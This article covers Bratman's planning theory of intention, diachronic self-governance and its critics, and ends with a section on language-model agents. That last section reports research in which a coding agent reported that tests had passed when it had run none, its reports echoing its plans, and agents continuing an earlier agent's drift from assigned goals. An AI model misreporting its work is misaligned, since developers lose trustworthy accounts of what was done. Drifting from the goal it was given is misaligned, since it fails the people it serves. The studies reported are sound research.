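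As for (D), she believes throughout that she will carry out the strategy if she keeps the intention. At each stage she is normally in a position to know all this about herself, which corresponds to (E).

The two cases differ in that the neighbours can influence each other, whereas what the candidate does this evening can't affect what she thought this morning. Bratman replied that influence runs only one way in some groups too. The people who began a medieval cathedral couldn't be influenced by the generations who finished it, yet they were all building one cathedral. He left open whether the same model helps to explain why judges follow the decisions of earlier courts.

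Bratman didn't mean that a person is literally a group. McClennen had come closer to that idea when he looked for a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman objected that a bargain needs two parties who can respond to each other, and the earlier self is gone by the time the later one breaks the deal. Acting together doesn't require a bargain. He also thought that acting together gave a more basic kind of unity than a life story does. That seems right, because the life of a man who went back and forth between his mother and the army for years might make an excellent story even though his plans never held together.

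The comparison fills the gap in the first argument. If governing oneself over time is like acting together with oneself, it involves the links that make the two alike, and planned activity provides those links. This doesn't depend on how strongly the person's reasons favour her plan. Two neighbours can build a fence together even if each thinks a hedge would have been just as good, and the student who stays with his mother acts together with his earlier self even though he still finds the alternatives incomparable. The argument is less compelling for someone who sees no value in acting together with herself. Bratman hoped the comparison would also help explain why self-governance over time matters to people, but a person can value cooperation with others without valuing anything similar in her own case.

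### The end of governing oneself over time

Temptation is a harder problem than shuffling. Suppose a man knows he will want to drink heavily at a party tonight and will regret it afterwards. This morning he resolves to have only one glass. At the party, as he foresaw, he judges it would be better to have more.

If he keeps his resolution, he acts against his present judgment, which normally counts as a failure of self-governance at the time. If he drinks, he breaks the links with his earlier plan. Either way he seems not to govern himself over time, but someone who resists the temptation to drink at a party looks like a model of self-governance.

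He could have bet a friend that he would stop at one glass, which would have given him a new reason to stop. Or he could have refused to reopen the question, as Holton recommends. Bratman thought both were useful, but he wanted to explain how a person can hold out without a bet, even after thinking the matter through again. He rejected several explanations before arriving at his own.

One suggestion is that the man should bring his present judgment into line with those he makes before and after the party. But at the party he thinks those other judgments are mistaken, so it's unclear why he should defer to them. This advice also wouldn't help Sartre's student, whose judgments don't change.

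Perhaps the resolution represents the man's standpoint better than his present judgment does. Bratman once tried to defend a view like this, but he came to think that the resolution and the judgment alone can't explain why the resolution should prevail, and that something else in the man's standpoint must favour it.

Howard Sobel had suggested that some people simply value steadfastness, and Wlodek Rabinowicz that plans people have already chosen may influence their preferences. Either would support sticking to a plan, but a bare concern with doing so looks like the same concern for tidiness, extended over time. Thomas Kelly argued that it can make sense to want to redeem one's past efforts so that they won't have been in vain. This is more than tidiness, but it doesn't apply to the man at the party, who only made a decision at breakfast and has no efforts to redeem.

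Bratman proposed that the further element is having self-governance over time as an end, meaning something a person cares about for its own sake. Unlike intentions, ends needn't all be achievable together, so a person can have this one alongside others that sometimes conflict with it. This end favours keeping the resolution, because doing so preserves the links between the man's plans. People might well think self-governance over time is worth wanting.

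The end applies only if the person is engaged in a planned activity and his standpoint, *with this end included*, would support a choice that keeps the links intact. An unconditional end would favour having as much self-governance as possible in one's life and, as Bratman notes, would count against taking a nap.

A made-up calculation shows how this works, though it sounds circular. Suppose that at the party the man's other concerns give heavy drinking a weight of 10 and stopping at one glass a weight of 6. His concern with governing himself over time would add 5 to stopping, raising it to 11, so the condition is met and the end applies. His whole standpoint now favours one glass. By stopping, he acts on his standpoint at the time and follows through on his plan, and he can revise his judgment about the second glass to match.

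Suppose an old friend has turned up unexpectedly, and a long evening of drinking with him has a weight of 14. Even with the extra 5, stopping has a weight of only 11. The condition isn't met, so the end doesn't count in favour of stopping. The man drops his resolution and governs himself at the time but not over time. Bratman claims only that willpower is sometimes a case of self-governance, and how often depends on how much a person cares about self-governance compared with other things.

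Bratman didn't think that governing oneself at a single time requires having self-governance as an end. A father who acts on his concern for his children may be fully governing himself, even if he has never thought about self-governance. Over time, an agent also faces the problem of fitting where she stands now to what she planned before, and Bratman saw the end of governing oneself over time as a planning agent's response to that problem.

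### The student and the toxin

When Sartre's student reconsiders, his other values already make staying acceptable, though their support is weak, so the condition is met without appeal to the end. Because he has already decided to stay, staying would keep the links between his plans intact and leaving would break them. The end therefore favours staying.

This may not make staying the better option overall, just as better rations would not settle the case for joining the Free French. Even after considering everything, including his concern with governing himself over time, the student may find only weak support for staying. Bratman's verdict on shuffling still holds. If the student stays, he governs himself both at each moment and over the whole period, but if he switches without new grounds, he governs himself only at each moment. So he has a reason against switching, even though staying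 hasn't become better than leaving.

The end of self-governance over time favours following through on intentions, so it might also seem to favour drinking Kavka's toxin. The woman intended at midnight to drink it and already has the money, and drinking would preserve the links between her intentions. One could reply that she cares more about not being ill than about governing herself over time, but Bratman saw no principled reason why this should always be so, having just allowed that a person can care more about self-governance than about another drink.

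Bratman relied instead on how the person will look back on her choice, since he took plans like hers to extend to that later reflection. The man who holds out at the party won't regret it the next day, so he acts together with his selves at breakfast and the next day. If the woman drinks the toxin, she acts together with her self at midnight but not with her later self, who will wish she had poured it away. Drinking therefore doesn't fit into self-governance over the whole period of her plan, and the end of governing herself over time doesn't support it. The no-regret condition of 1998 thus becomes part of a larger theory and no longer has to explain by itself why anyone should keep a resolution.

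The answer depends on the plan extending to the agent's later reflection. Someone could presumably plan to get the money and drink the toxin, and consider the plan finished after drinking it. Bratman says only that plans frequently extend to later reflection, and he assumes that this one does, which is natural if the agent expects to spend the money.

### Why the end survives reflection

A planning agent might still ask why she should have this end. According to David Grčki's review of the 2018 book, Bratman imagines a conversation with a planning agent called Kate, who asks whether she has any reason to be one and whether she could be one only when it suits her. He answers that planning is bound up with governing her own life, which she should value, and that she can't switch it on and off because it is built into how her mind works.

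Some philosophers would give Kate a stronger answer. Velleman held that acting at all involves aiming to make sense to oneself. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, rejected this kind of argument. There can be agents who pursue goals without planning, and he didn't think agency alone commits anyone to governing herself over time.

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman argued only that someone who is already a planning agent and already capable of governing herself over time is under rational pressure to have self-governance as an end. He didn't think the value of self-governance was enough to create this pressure, because there are too many good things for anyone to pursue them all in a finite life, and a person isn't irrational for having no interest in music. His claim doesn't imply that a creature without these capacities should acquire them. He also thought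 that the exceptions for trivial, tragic and preface-like cases didn't arise here.

In the summary of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman calls the end of self-governance a "rationally self-sustaining keystone" of the planning norms. Like the keystone of an arch, the end supports the norms and is held in place by them. Suppose Kate has this end. She then has a reason to follow the norms on each occasion, because following them is part of governing herself. The end also gives her a reason to keep it, since having it steadies her against temptation and shuffling and so helps her govern herself over time. The norms that she has good reason to accept favour keeping it too. She can therefore reflect on the whole arrangement without finding a reason to give it up.

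This wouldn't persuade someone who started with neither the norms nor the end, and Bratman didn't claim that it would. He compared the end's position to part of the British philosopher Peter Strawson's account of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. These attitudes respond to whether other people show us good will, ill will or indifference. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. Strawson thought that this concern with how others regard us runs through the whole practice of holding people responsible. We can criticise particular cases of resentment from within the practice, but we don't need to prove from outside it that people should care about good will.

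Bratman gave self-governance the same role among planning agents. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes the end as "entrenched, though contingent". People could have lacked it, just as they could have been indifferent to one another's good will, but it organises much of the practical thinking of those who have it. The parallel depends on the end being entrenched. Hardly anyone is free of resentment, but the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that most people care nearly as much about running their own lives.

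### A modest conservatism about plans

If planning agents have this end, they have a reason to give their earlier decisions some weight. Bratman calls the resulting principle modest plan conservatism. According to Grčki, the principle is roughly that if a person can make a choice that continues her self-governance both at the time and over time, it is to some extent irrational for her to make one that blocks it.

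This is conservative because a person's earlier decision can matter even if her reasons for it were no better than her reasons for the alternative. Sartre denied this. He described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit, comes near the gaming table, and discovers "the total inefficacy of the past resolution". On Sartre's view, the gambler has to decide again, and treating yesterday's resolution as binding would be bad faith, a way of hiding from his freedom. Bratman replies that the gambler can acknowledge his freedom and still have a reason to follow through, because he cares about governing his life over time and yesterday's resolution is part of that life.

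It is modest because a person can often set the earlier plan aside without fault. She may learn something new, as the law student might, or other things may matter more to her by the time she has to act. Bratman accepted Sartre's observation that a prior project sometimes "collapses into the past" when a new one takes its place.

Abraham's journey is a severe test of the principle. Broome holds that Abraham may repudiate his intention at the foot of the mountain without any reason to. On Bratman's view, if Abraham still finds obedience and his son's life incomparable, turning back without new grounds is shuffling, and he has some reason to go on. It is disturbing that this counts at all in favour of killing Isaac, but it is one reason among others, and it lapses if Abraham comes to see, even at the last moment, that his son's life matters more.

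## Objections to the self-governance account, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 the philosopher Luca Ferrero denied Bratman's claim that switching between incomparable options, without new grounds, makes a person less self-governing. Abraham has some reason to go on to the mountain only if that claim is true. Bratman was then defending a strict norm, which says that it is always irrational, considered locally, for a person to intend to do something later, remain confident that her grounds adequately support it, and yet drop the intention when the time comes.

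Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, argued that this norm adds nothing when a person can see that her grounds are decisive, because she should then do what they favour whether or not she already intended to. The norm makes a difference only when she has equally adequate grounds for doing something else, and Ferrero thought it was wrong about those cases.

### Switching when nothing depends on it

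Suppose the driver who chose Highway 280 has told a friend to wait beside it. Taking 101 would now leave the friend stranded, so the two roads are no longer equally good, and the driver has an ordinary reason to stick to 280. If he has arranged nothing, the roads are still equally good when he reaches the junction. Ferrero sees nothing irrational in his taking 101 after all, since the switch would undo nothing he has done because of his plan. If the driver had spent ten minutes looking up petrol stations on 280, Ferrero would call it the sunk-cost fallacy to stick to 280 for that reason, because those ten minutes are gone whichever road he takes.

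Ferrero accepted that constant switching is wasteful. A woman who can't rank Italian classes above pottery classes, and changes from one to the other every week, will learn neither. She would do well to adopt a policy against switching, but on Ferrero's view this is only because of the policy's long-run results, and no single switch is irrational. Bratman had been looking for a stronger reason against switching, one that applies in each case.

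Ferrero proposed two norms of his own. In the first, an intention serves as a summary of earlier thinking. If a person has little time to think, remembers her intention correctly and believes that it is still warranted, she should keep it, unless she replaces it with an intention she takes to be equally well supported. The second norm requires a person who intends an activity that takes time to believe that she will go on approving of it until it is finished, provided she is still able to do it. Someone who intends to spend three years writing a novel but expects to stop caring about it after one year violates this norm, though he could comply by intending only to start.

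Ferrero also questioned whether intentions have the function of settling matters when a person's reasons stay evenly balanced. This challenge led Bratman to look beyond the argument from function and compare a person over time with neighbours building a fence. That reply works only if acting together with oneself matters apart from what it achieves, and it's hard to see what the driver loses by changing roads. Sartre's student is a better case for Bratman. He may have found work near home and promised his mother he would stay, so a good deal of planning depends on his decision, but because the options are incomparable, none of that planning need make staying the better one. Ferrero describes lasting ties as cases in which planning has no role, which is much less true of the student than of the driver.

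### From one time to many

Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, grants Bratman's argument for norms at a single time but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can support further norms. The two cases do differ, since the woman with two plans for Saturday has no clear stand on the museum, while the student is clearly for staying on Monday and clearly for leaving on Tuesday. Bratman therefore needs a further premise to criticise the student's switch, and the one he gives is that planning agents have self-governance over time as an end.

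This seems to let bootstrapping back in. The student had no more reason to stay than to leave, but because he decided to stay, he now has an extra reason to do so. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance: Replies to Andreou, Tenenbaum, and Velleman*, Bratman (2021) maintained that self-governance over time supports the basic planning norms, and that his appeal to it as an end need not lead to unacceptable bootstrapping. He could point out that the new reason comes from something the student already cares about, applies only if his whole standpoint would support staying, and doesn't extend to drinking toxins. This is a fair defence against the charge of making reasons out of nothing, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a bare decision should leave the case for each option unchanged.

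In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum tries to explain rationality over time with less reliance on intentions, proposing that the main role in the theory "should be given back to actions". One of his cases is a person writing a book. On most afternoons she would rather do something else, and no single afternoon off will stop her from finishing. But if she takes off every afternoon she would like to, she won't finish, and she would rather work on all of them than not finish. She then fails to take sufficient means to her end, though she didn't go wrong on any particular afternoon. This account doesn't need a norm of sticking to intentions. But it also doesn't explain why, having decided on Monday to write on Thursday, she should write on Thursday and not on Friday, which is the sort of question Bratman's norm of stability was meant to answer.

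Chrisoula Andreou likewise drew attention to whole patterns of action. The man at the party may approve of a pattern of stopping at one glass, which might explain how he resists a second. Bratman replied that such assessments are common and important but need not play a fundamental role in keeping a resolution.

Tenenbaum also observed that a norm about "a time" need not concern an instant. Bratman agreed, and tentatively suggested that a time is a short interval in which the person's basic concerns and plans stay the same, she doesn't reconsider them, and her plans don't divide the interval into stages. So when the student reopens his decision, the case no longer concerns a single time, and norms for a single time can't settle what he should do.

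Shemmer disputes even the part of the argument that Tenenbaum grants, arguing that self-governance can't show that people have a reason on every particular occasion to be consistent at a time. The woman's values and other plans might all favour the museum, while her intention to take the boat is left over from last month and she has barely thought about it since. It would then seem clear enough where she stands, although her plans conflict. Bratman could reply that if the leftover intention would still lead her to book a ticket, it is still part of her standpoint. Shemmer thinks people do have general reasons to be consistent, and that these are enough for Bratman's larger aim of showing that plans are central to practical thinking.

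### Norms for a moment

Brian Hedden rejects all rational norms that govern attitudes over time. On his theory, time-slice rationality, every rational requirement concerns a person's attitudes at a single time, and she should treat her own past and future attitudes much as she would treat someone else's. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, calls Hedden's book on the subject "impressively learned and ingenious, if somewhat maddening".

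Suppose two travellers wake up on Sunday with the same beliefs, desires and intentions. One decided on Wednesday to fly but has forgotten, while the other never decided. If neither gets up to catch the plane, Hedden's theory implies that they are equally rational, because they differ only in their pasts. Ferrero agrees about forgetting, because his norm for keeping an intention applies only to intentions the person still has. The forgetful traveller therefore doesn't violate it, though her memory may be faulty.

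In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (*Analysis*, 2017), Snedegar argued that there must be at least one norm for reasoning over time, which requires people to fill in their partial plans. Cullity's would-be opera singer never gets round to arranging her lessons, yet she may break no norm that applies to each day separately.

Hedden (2017) defended his theory in the same symposium, in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman*. One answer open to him is that the singer should look at her record. If a colleague had promised every day for three years to book the lessons and had never done it, she wouldn't rely on him to do it tomorrow. If she judges her future self the same way, she should conclude that the lessons won't happen unless she arranges them now. The ordinary demand for means-end coherence then applies today. This is a good answer for a practised procrastinator,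 but not for someone in her first months of delay, who has no such record. Snedegar explored how a norm that applies at a single time might account for such cases.

Most of Bratman's norms already apply to a single time, so he could accept much of Hedden's theory. But he would have to give up the norm of stability, and with it the criticism of the student who switches.

### Lives in segments

In *Segmented Agency* (2013), Elijah Millgram objects that Bratman's theory connects too much of a person's life. He focuses on policies about what to count as a reason and how much weight to give it. Because these policies last for years and control many smaller plans, he calls them a "cross-temporal spine" of a person's agency. On Bratman's account, they help make her the same person over time, which is why they can count as her own standpoint when her desires conflict.

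Millgram argues that the self-governance account fits human beings badly because they are serial hyperspecialisers, who adapt themselves closely to one way of life and later to another. An invented example is a gymnast who retires at twenty-two and becomes a tax lawyer. For years she cared about straight knees and clean landings, and nothing in her old policies tells her what makes a good tax opinion. She has to learn what counts as a reason in her new work. Millgram says lives like this come in segments, and he distinguishes them from fragmented lives, in which a person is always at odds with herself. The gymnast may be well organised within each segment.

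The move between segments is difficult for Bratman to explain. If a person's policies settle what counts as a reason for her, she has to use them in deciding whether to keep them. Millgram concludes that, on this account, someone whose policies are wrong "all the way down" can't properly respond by deciding on a new way to live.

Bratman gives a partial answer in his 2017 essay. There he describes self-governance over time as concerning a particular planned activity, and the plan determines the period that matters. The gymnast can therefore govern herself throughout her athletic career and again throughout her legal one, but this doesn't explain how she governs herself in changing from one to the other. She may have some higher-level plan that covers both, such as earning a living by doing something difficult, but it would be too general to help her much in deciding how to be a lawyer.

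Millgram also doubts that such policies really express what a person thinks, since she adopts them to settle questions that her values leave open. He compares them to university honour codes that require lecturers to presume that students don't cheat. A lecturer can follow the code while being sure that a student didn't write the essay she submitted. Someone who gives a consideration double weight only because she had to pick some weight might be pretending in the same way. Bratman could answer with the mother who is choosing between jobs. She already believes that time with her children matters, and her policy settles only how much it will count, so she needn't pretend, whereas the lecturer has to act against what he believes.

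Reviewing Bratman's 2018 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Millgram questioned whether many people have self-governance as an end. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that a great many would love to be swept away by passion or sudden danger. People also have children and take jobs under capricious employers, though both make their lives harder to plan, and they use mobile phones to rearrange their days almost minute by minute. This evidence does not refute Bratman's claim that planning agents are under rational pressure to have this end, because people can fail to have an end they are under pressure to have.

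Millgram's example of a battalion commander is harder to answer. The commander lets others decide what he will do, and they expect him to plan coherently. Suppose he orders his troops to cross a bridge at noon and his engineers to blow it up at eleven. He seems to make the same mistake as a person who makes inconsistent plans for her own weekend, so the explanation should be the same, but it's odd to explain his mistake as a failure to govern himself. Bratman could say that by accepting his orders the commander makes the operation part of his own standpoint. This is plausible if he obeys willingly, but if he obeys only because he would rather not decide anything, the older pragmatic account explains the mistake more simply, since plans like his are useless for coordinating anyone.

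### A story for one's later self

Following a plan can also seem to threaten self-governance. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe someone who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, then walks to the restaurant at noon and orders one. If she is simply abiding by her morning decision, her earlier self seems to be in charge of her, and it isn't obvious how she is acting autonomously at noon.

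Hinchman thinks an intention guides a person in something like the way a story does. He describes a toddler who piles pillows at one end of a sofa and says he is building a fort to keep safe from the animals. The story helps organise what the child does next, and he protests if an adult interrupts it. An adult who intends to keep to a diet is also telling a story, in which the self who will face the dessert tray is a character. Her audience is a still later self, who will look back on her decision and what she did about it. Hinchman had called this the "twice-future" perspective in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), and compared its role to that of potential co-conspirators when people commit themselves to one another.

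In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) doubts that there is any "metaphysical imperative" to maintain one's identity through time. According to Hinchman, Holton requires too little of an intention by treating it as a way of getting something one wants, and Bratman requires too much by treating it as a way of holding oneself together as a person. Hinchman points to an addict who hates his addiction but plans for it, and whose intentions can be quite stable without his actions being fully his own. When dessert arrives, a dieter may find her intention unfortunate or even unfair, but she can still carry it out without reconsidering if the story makes sense to her as a whole and she is "swept along" by it.

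Bratman can accept the example of the addict, since he never held that a stable plan is enough for self-governance. Telling a story about oneself doesn't obviously rule out shuffling between plans, because Sartre's student can tell a believable story on Monday about staying and another on Tuesday about leaving. Hinchman needs some reason for the later self to prefer Monday's story, and it's difficult to find one without relying on the kind of links between plans that Bratman describes.

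### Plans that bend

In his early work Bratman assumed, for simplicity, that people give up an intention only by reconsidering it. He noted exceptions, such as an earthquake, in which he might drop his plan to play bridge that evening without reconsidering it. Makowski argues that smaller disruptions of this kind are common in life, and that plans therefore need a further norm, plasticity, a readiness to modify a plan in response to new information about one's surroundings.

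Makowski imagines planning a holiday in Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. If his usual airline goes on strike, he books another. If a tsunami floods the region he meant to visit, he starts planning a trip to Singapore. A businessman called Mark does worse because he prepares his company for a merger, reorganising the staff and paying for advertising, without considering any other outcome. When the other company finds a better opportunity and withdraws, Mark's company suffers huge losses.

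Makowski argues that self-governance must leave room for changes of plan, as when a traveller who plans to see Asia drops Japan after a tsunami. Otherwise, people could govern themselves only in stable surroundings. Bratman's theory already allows the traveller to abandon his earlier intention. The strict norm of 2012 applies only to someone who still thinks her grounds are adequate, and the tsunami removes the grounds for going to Japan. The larger plan to see Asia also survives the change.

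Mark went wrong before there was any bad news to respond to. He had no fallback, but neither stability nor means-end coherence requires one. Whether he needed one depends on the odds. Suppose a fallback would have cost 10 and saved him 100 if the merger collapsed. With a 5 per cent chance of collapse, it would have saved him 5 on average and wasn't worth buying. With a 30 per cent chance, it would have saved him 30 on average and was worth buying. Plasticity in this sense looks more like good advice that depends on how changeable the world is than like a demand on every plan. The value of commitment in the Tileworld depended on the same thing.

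### How people actually plan

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman also argues that a common capacity for planning underlies both how one person organises activity over time and how small groups, such as string quartets, organise theirs. His 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency* extends this to institutions such as city councils, corporations and states, according to Stanford University's summary. He calls the general claim the core capacity thesis.

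Critics have asked how anyone could find out whether Bratman's thesis is true of actual people. Bratman defends it with an idea of function from the philosopher Robert Cummins, on which a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. The heart's function is to pump, because pumping is its contribution to circulation. Bratman nests such functions, so that planning contributes to what individuals can do over time and to what small groups and institutions can do. But an account of how planning *could* hold a quartet together doesn't show that it does, because the players might manage largely by habit and by watching one another.

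Some young children and many animals probably don't plan in Bratman's sense, yet they can have complex social lives. This doesn't refute the thesis, which is about human practical organisation in general, and Bratman allows that less demanding psychological states may sometimes take the place of plans when people act together. The allowance is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because a group that works without plans may be relying on such a substitute. Studying people who have lost much of their ability to plan after a brain injury would be more informative. If the thesis is right, they should have trouble with shared projects and institutional duties even where their other social skills are intact.

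*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning, a theory of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then simulate possible sequences of actions before acting and work out which has the best expected outcome. The abstract proposes that planning is simply this kind of simulation.

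The evidence comes from choice tasks with several stages. In a typical two-stage task, a person first chooses between options A and B. Option A usually leads to a second choice, X, and occasionally to another, Y, while B usually leads to Y. The person then chooses again and may win some money. Suppose the usual result has a probability of 70 per cent, and the best option at X pays out 40 per cent of the time and the best at Y 60 per cent. The chance of winning is then:

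- with A, 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46;
- with B, 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54.

So B is the better first choice. Now suppose someone picks A, happens to land at Y, and wins. She will pick A again if she merely repeats whatever won, but she will be more inclined to pick B if she uses a model of the task, because B usually leads to Y. People's first choices reflect these probabilities and what they can win at the second stage, which is good evidence that they look ahead.

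The abstract disputes two of Bratman's claims. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. But if planning is simulation, then planning is itself deliberation, and an intention can at best accompany it. The second is that an intention turns a person's attention from ends to means. In a simulation, the value of an end depends on the steps that lead to it, so the agent selects both together.

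This is partly right. A traveller deciding whether to fly on Sunday should have some idea whether she can reach the airport. But she can't simulate everything. Ten decisions with three options each give her 3^10, or 59,049, ways to carry out the trip. If she settles the flight first and then the rest one at a time, she compares at most thirty options. According to the abstract, people can limit this work by simulating at different levels of detail, treating "get a drink" as a single option that combines many small movements. But choosing the coarse option first and filling in details later is close to what Bratman means by a partial plan.

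The tasks also don't test plans that span days. A round lasts seconds, the person has nothing else to arrange in the meantime, and nobody relies on her first choice, so she could rethink the second stage from scratch and lose almost nothing. The traveller who decides on Wednesday has to keep her decision until Sunday while she does other things. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) points out that in Bratman's theory intentions store the results of deliberation, and that without them nothing would connect making a plan with acting on it later. Simulation may well explain how the traveller chose the flight on Wednesday. To find out whether it also explains what she does on Sunday, an experimenter would have to let several days pass between the stages, change the payoffs slightly, and see whether people work out the choice again or do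 what they had decided.

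## Whether the norms apply to language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

Whether an agent follows its earlier decisions or reconsiders them is now a practical question for people who build AI systems. In a language-model agent, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) chooses actions, uses tools such as a file editor, and works through multi-step tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kwa and colleagues that the length of task that models could complete about half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On a long task, an agent has to make some decisions early and rely on them later.

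The planning machines of the 1980s and 1990s had separate stores for beliefs, desires and plans, so a researcher could identify an intention in them. Most language-model agents have no such stores, and their plans are part of the text the model generates. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) warned in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that designers increasingly treat notions such as intention as unnecessary, and thought this would harm the engineering of larger systems.

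A written plan could still function as an intention. On Bratman's account, an intention prompts the agent to work out how to carry it out, rules out conflicting options, resists reconsideration, and controls what the agent does when the time comes. Cariani points out that whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires matters little to someone designing an artificial agent, as long as intentions have their own role in the design.

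### A task in two sessions

Suppose a developer who runs an online shop asks an agent to move her customer records from an old database to a new one without closing the shop. In the first session, the agent writes a plan in a notes file:

1. Set up the new database.
2. Change the shop's software so that it saves every new record in both databases.
3. Copy the old records across.
4. Make the shop read from the new database.
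5. Delete the old one.

The agent adds that nobody should change the layout of the old customer table before step 3 is done, because the copying program depends on that layout. It finishes the first two steps and the session ends. The next day, a new session starts with the notes file but no other memory of the first. The agent also finds a request from the developer's colleague to add a phone number column to the old customer table by that afternoon.

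If the notes work as an intention, step 3 gives the agent a problem to solve, such as how to copy a million records without slowing down the shop, and the agent will then copy them. It won't simply add the column, because that conflicts with the plan, but it might offer to add it after the copying. It also won't reopen the choice of database just because it would now pick a different one.

But the agent may instead read the notes as a description of something one could do, the way a person might read a plan for robbing a bank. It might then add the column, because that is the latest request, and start a copying program that no longer works.

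A third possibility, which is harder to detect, is that the agent ignores the notes, thinks the task through again and arrives at the same five steps. An experimenter could distinguish this from keeping a plan by making a rival database slightly more attractive between the sessions and seeing whether the agent switches. Testing the reinforcement-learning objection to Bratman would require much the same experiment on people.

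### What agents do with the plans they state

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions, most of them with the agent Claude Code, from real developers' projects. They compared what the agent planned, what an automatic log recorded it doing, and what it told the developer at the end. To compare plans with actions, they sorted the steps in both into six types, such as reading files, editing files and running commands.

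In the 2,646 sessions with both a recognisable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the steps they had stated. The researchers also measured how far the agents departed from the planned order:

divergence = 1 − (most planned steps found in the log in the planned order ÷ number of planned steps)

For example, if an agent plans to read a file, edit it and then run the tests, but runs the tests before editing, at most two of the three steps are in the planned order, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The average divergence was 0.36.

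These figures suggest that agents follow their stated plans fairly loosely, but the figures don't distinguish forgetting a step from dropping it for a good reason. An agent that finds the fault in a different file than it expected should change its plan. How far an agent departed from its plan also did not predict whether a developer later changed the code the agent wrote, so many departures may have been sensible.

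The study could undercount or overcount abandoned steps. An agent that planned to run the tests but only ran a search would still have run a command, so the study could miss the abandoned step. A language model extracted the steps from the agents' prose, and in a hand check 33 of the 171 steps it listed weren't in the text, so agents would seem to abandon some steps they had never planned.

Some agents both filled in a task list and described their plans in prose, and the two overlapped little. The lists usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose covered the next few steps and came after the agent had read some code. This pattern fits a partial plan whose details the agent fills in as it goes, but it also fits an agent that has lost track of its list.

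When agents had kept to their plans, their final reports tended to match the log, but the further they had departed, the more their reports resembled the original plan. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had not run any. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied messages to developers, and agents may be more accurate in notes for their own use. But if the agent in the shop example did only part of step 2 and recorded the whole step as done, the second session could make a plan that was fully consistent with its beliefs and still lose customers' records.

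### Taking over earlier work

An agent that continues earlier work may also adopt the faults in that work. Menon and colleagues had agents run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. They took the simulation from Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), in which every agent tended to drift further from its goal under such pressure.

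Newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when newer models took over after 30 steps from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although their instructions were still to maximise profit.

The models that continued the drift were stable in a sense, but they followed a pattern of conduct rather than the decision that was supposed to guide it. Bratman's norm of stability protects decisions, so if the first session had carelessly changed the old customer table, the second should not treat that change as a precedent.

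In another version, the agents had to minimise emissions first and then pursue profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. This looks like means-end incoherence, since their instructions told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now.

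### Remembering to act later

To carry out an intention to take a cab at six, the traveller has to notice that it is six. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent carries on with an ordinary activity, such as making breakfast, and decides whether any of its pending tasks is due. Some tasks are due at a certain time and others after a certain event, and sometimes the agent can learn of the event only by checking its email or another source.

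Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups and scored them with a measure that penalises missed tasks and actions at the wrong time. In the best set-up, agents could choose to receive regular prompts to check their sources. The models averaged 65.1 per cent in this set-up, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1 per cent. But in every set-up, the eight models together completed no more than half of the tasks they had to remember from one day to another, and no more than half of those that changed along the way.

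One set-up gave agents a running list of pending tasks, much like the notes in the shop example. The list reduced actions at the wrong time from 199 to 134. But agents with the list completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks that ran from one day to another, compared with 44.6 per cent for agents without it. The week has seven such tasks, so over eight models the difference is 4 cases out of 56. That is too small to show that lists do harm, but this one apparently did little to help agents remember overnight.

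An agent with a list of things to do still has to recognise when to do them. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, designed a memory that treats keeping track of what to do and recognising when to do it as separate jobs. In their example, a user asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions may remind the agent of the request, but the agent should wait for approval. The memory stores the aim and any condition for acting on it, and leaves the exact action open until it is time to act. It removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, and any intention the user withdraws.

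This memory design is close to a store of partial plans, with rules like Cohen and Levesque's for dropping them. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench from 52 per cent without a memory to 76 per cent. A rival memory design reached 73 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on this design.

### Promises without means

Bratman's norm of means-end coherence applies to the means an agent believes it must settle now. A person who promises to remind a friend tomorrow can usually wait until then to work out how, but a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it has to work this out during its reply. If it has a scheduling tool, it has to use the tool before the reply ends, because otherwise it won't be running when the reminder is due.

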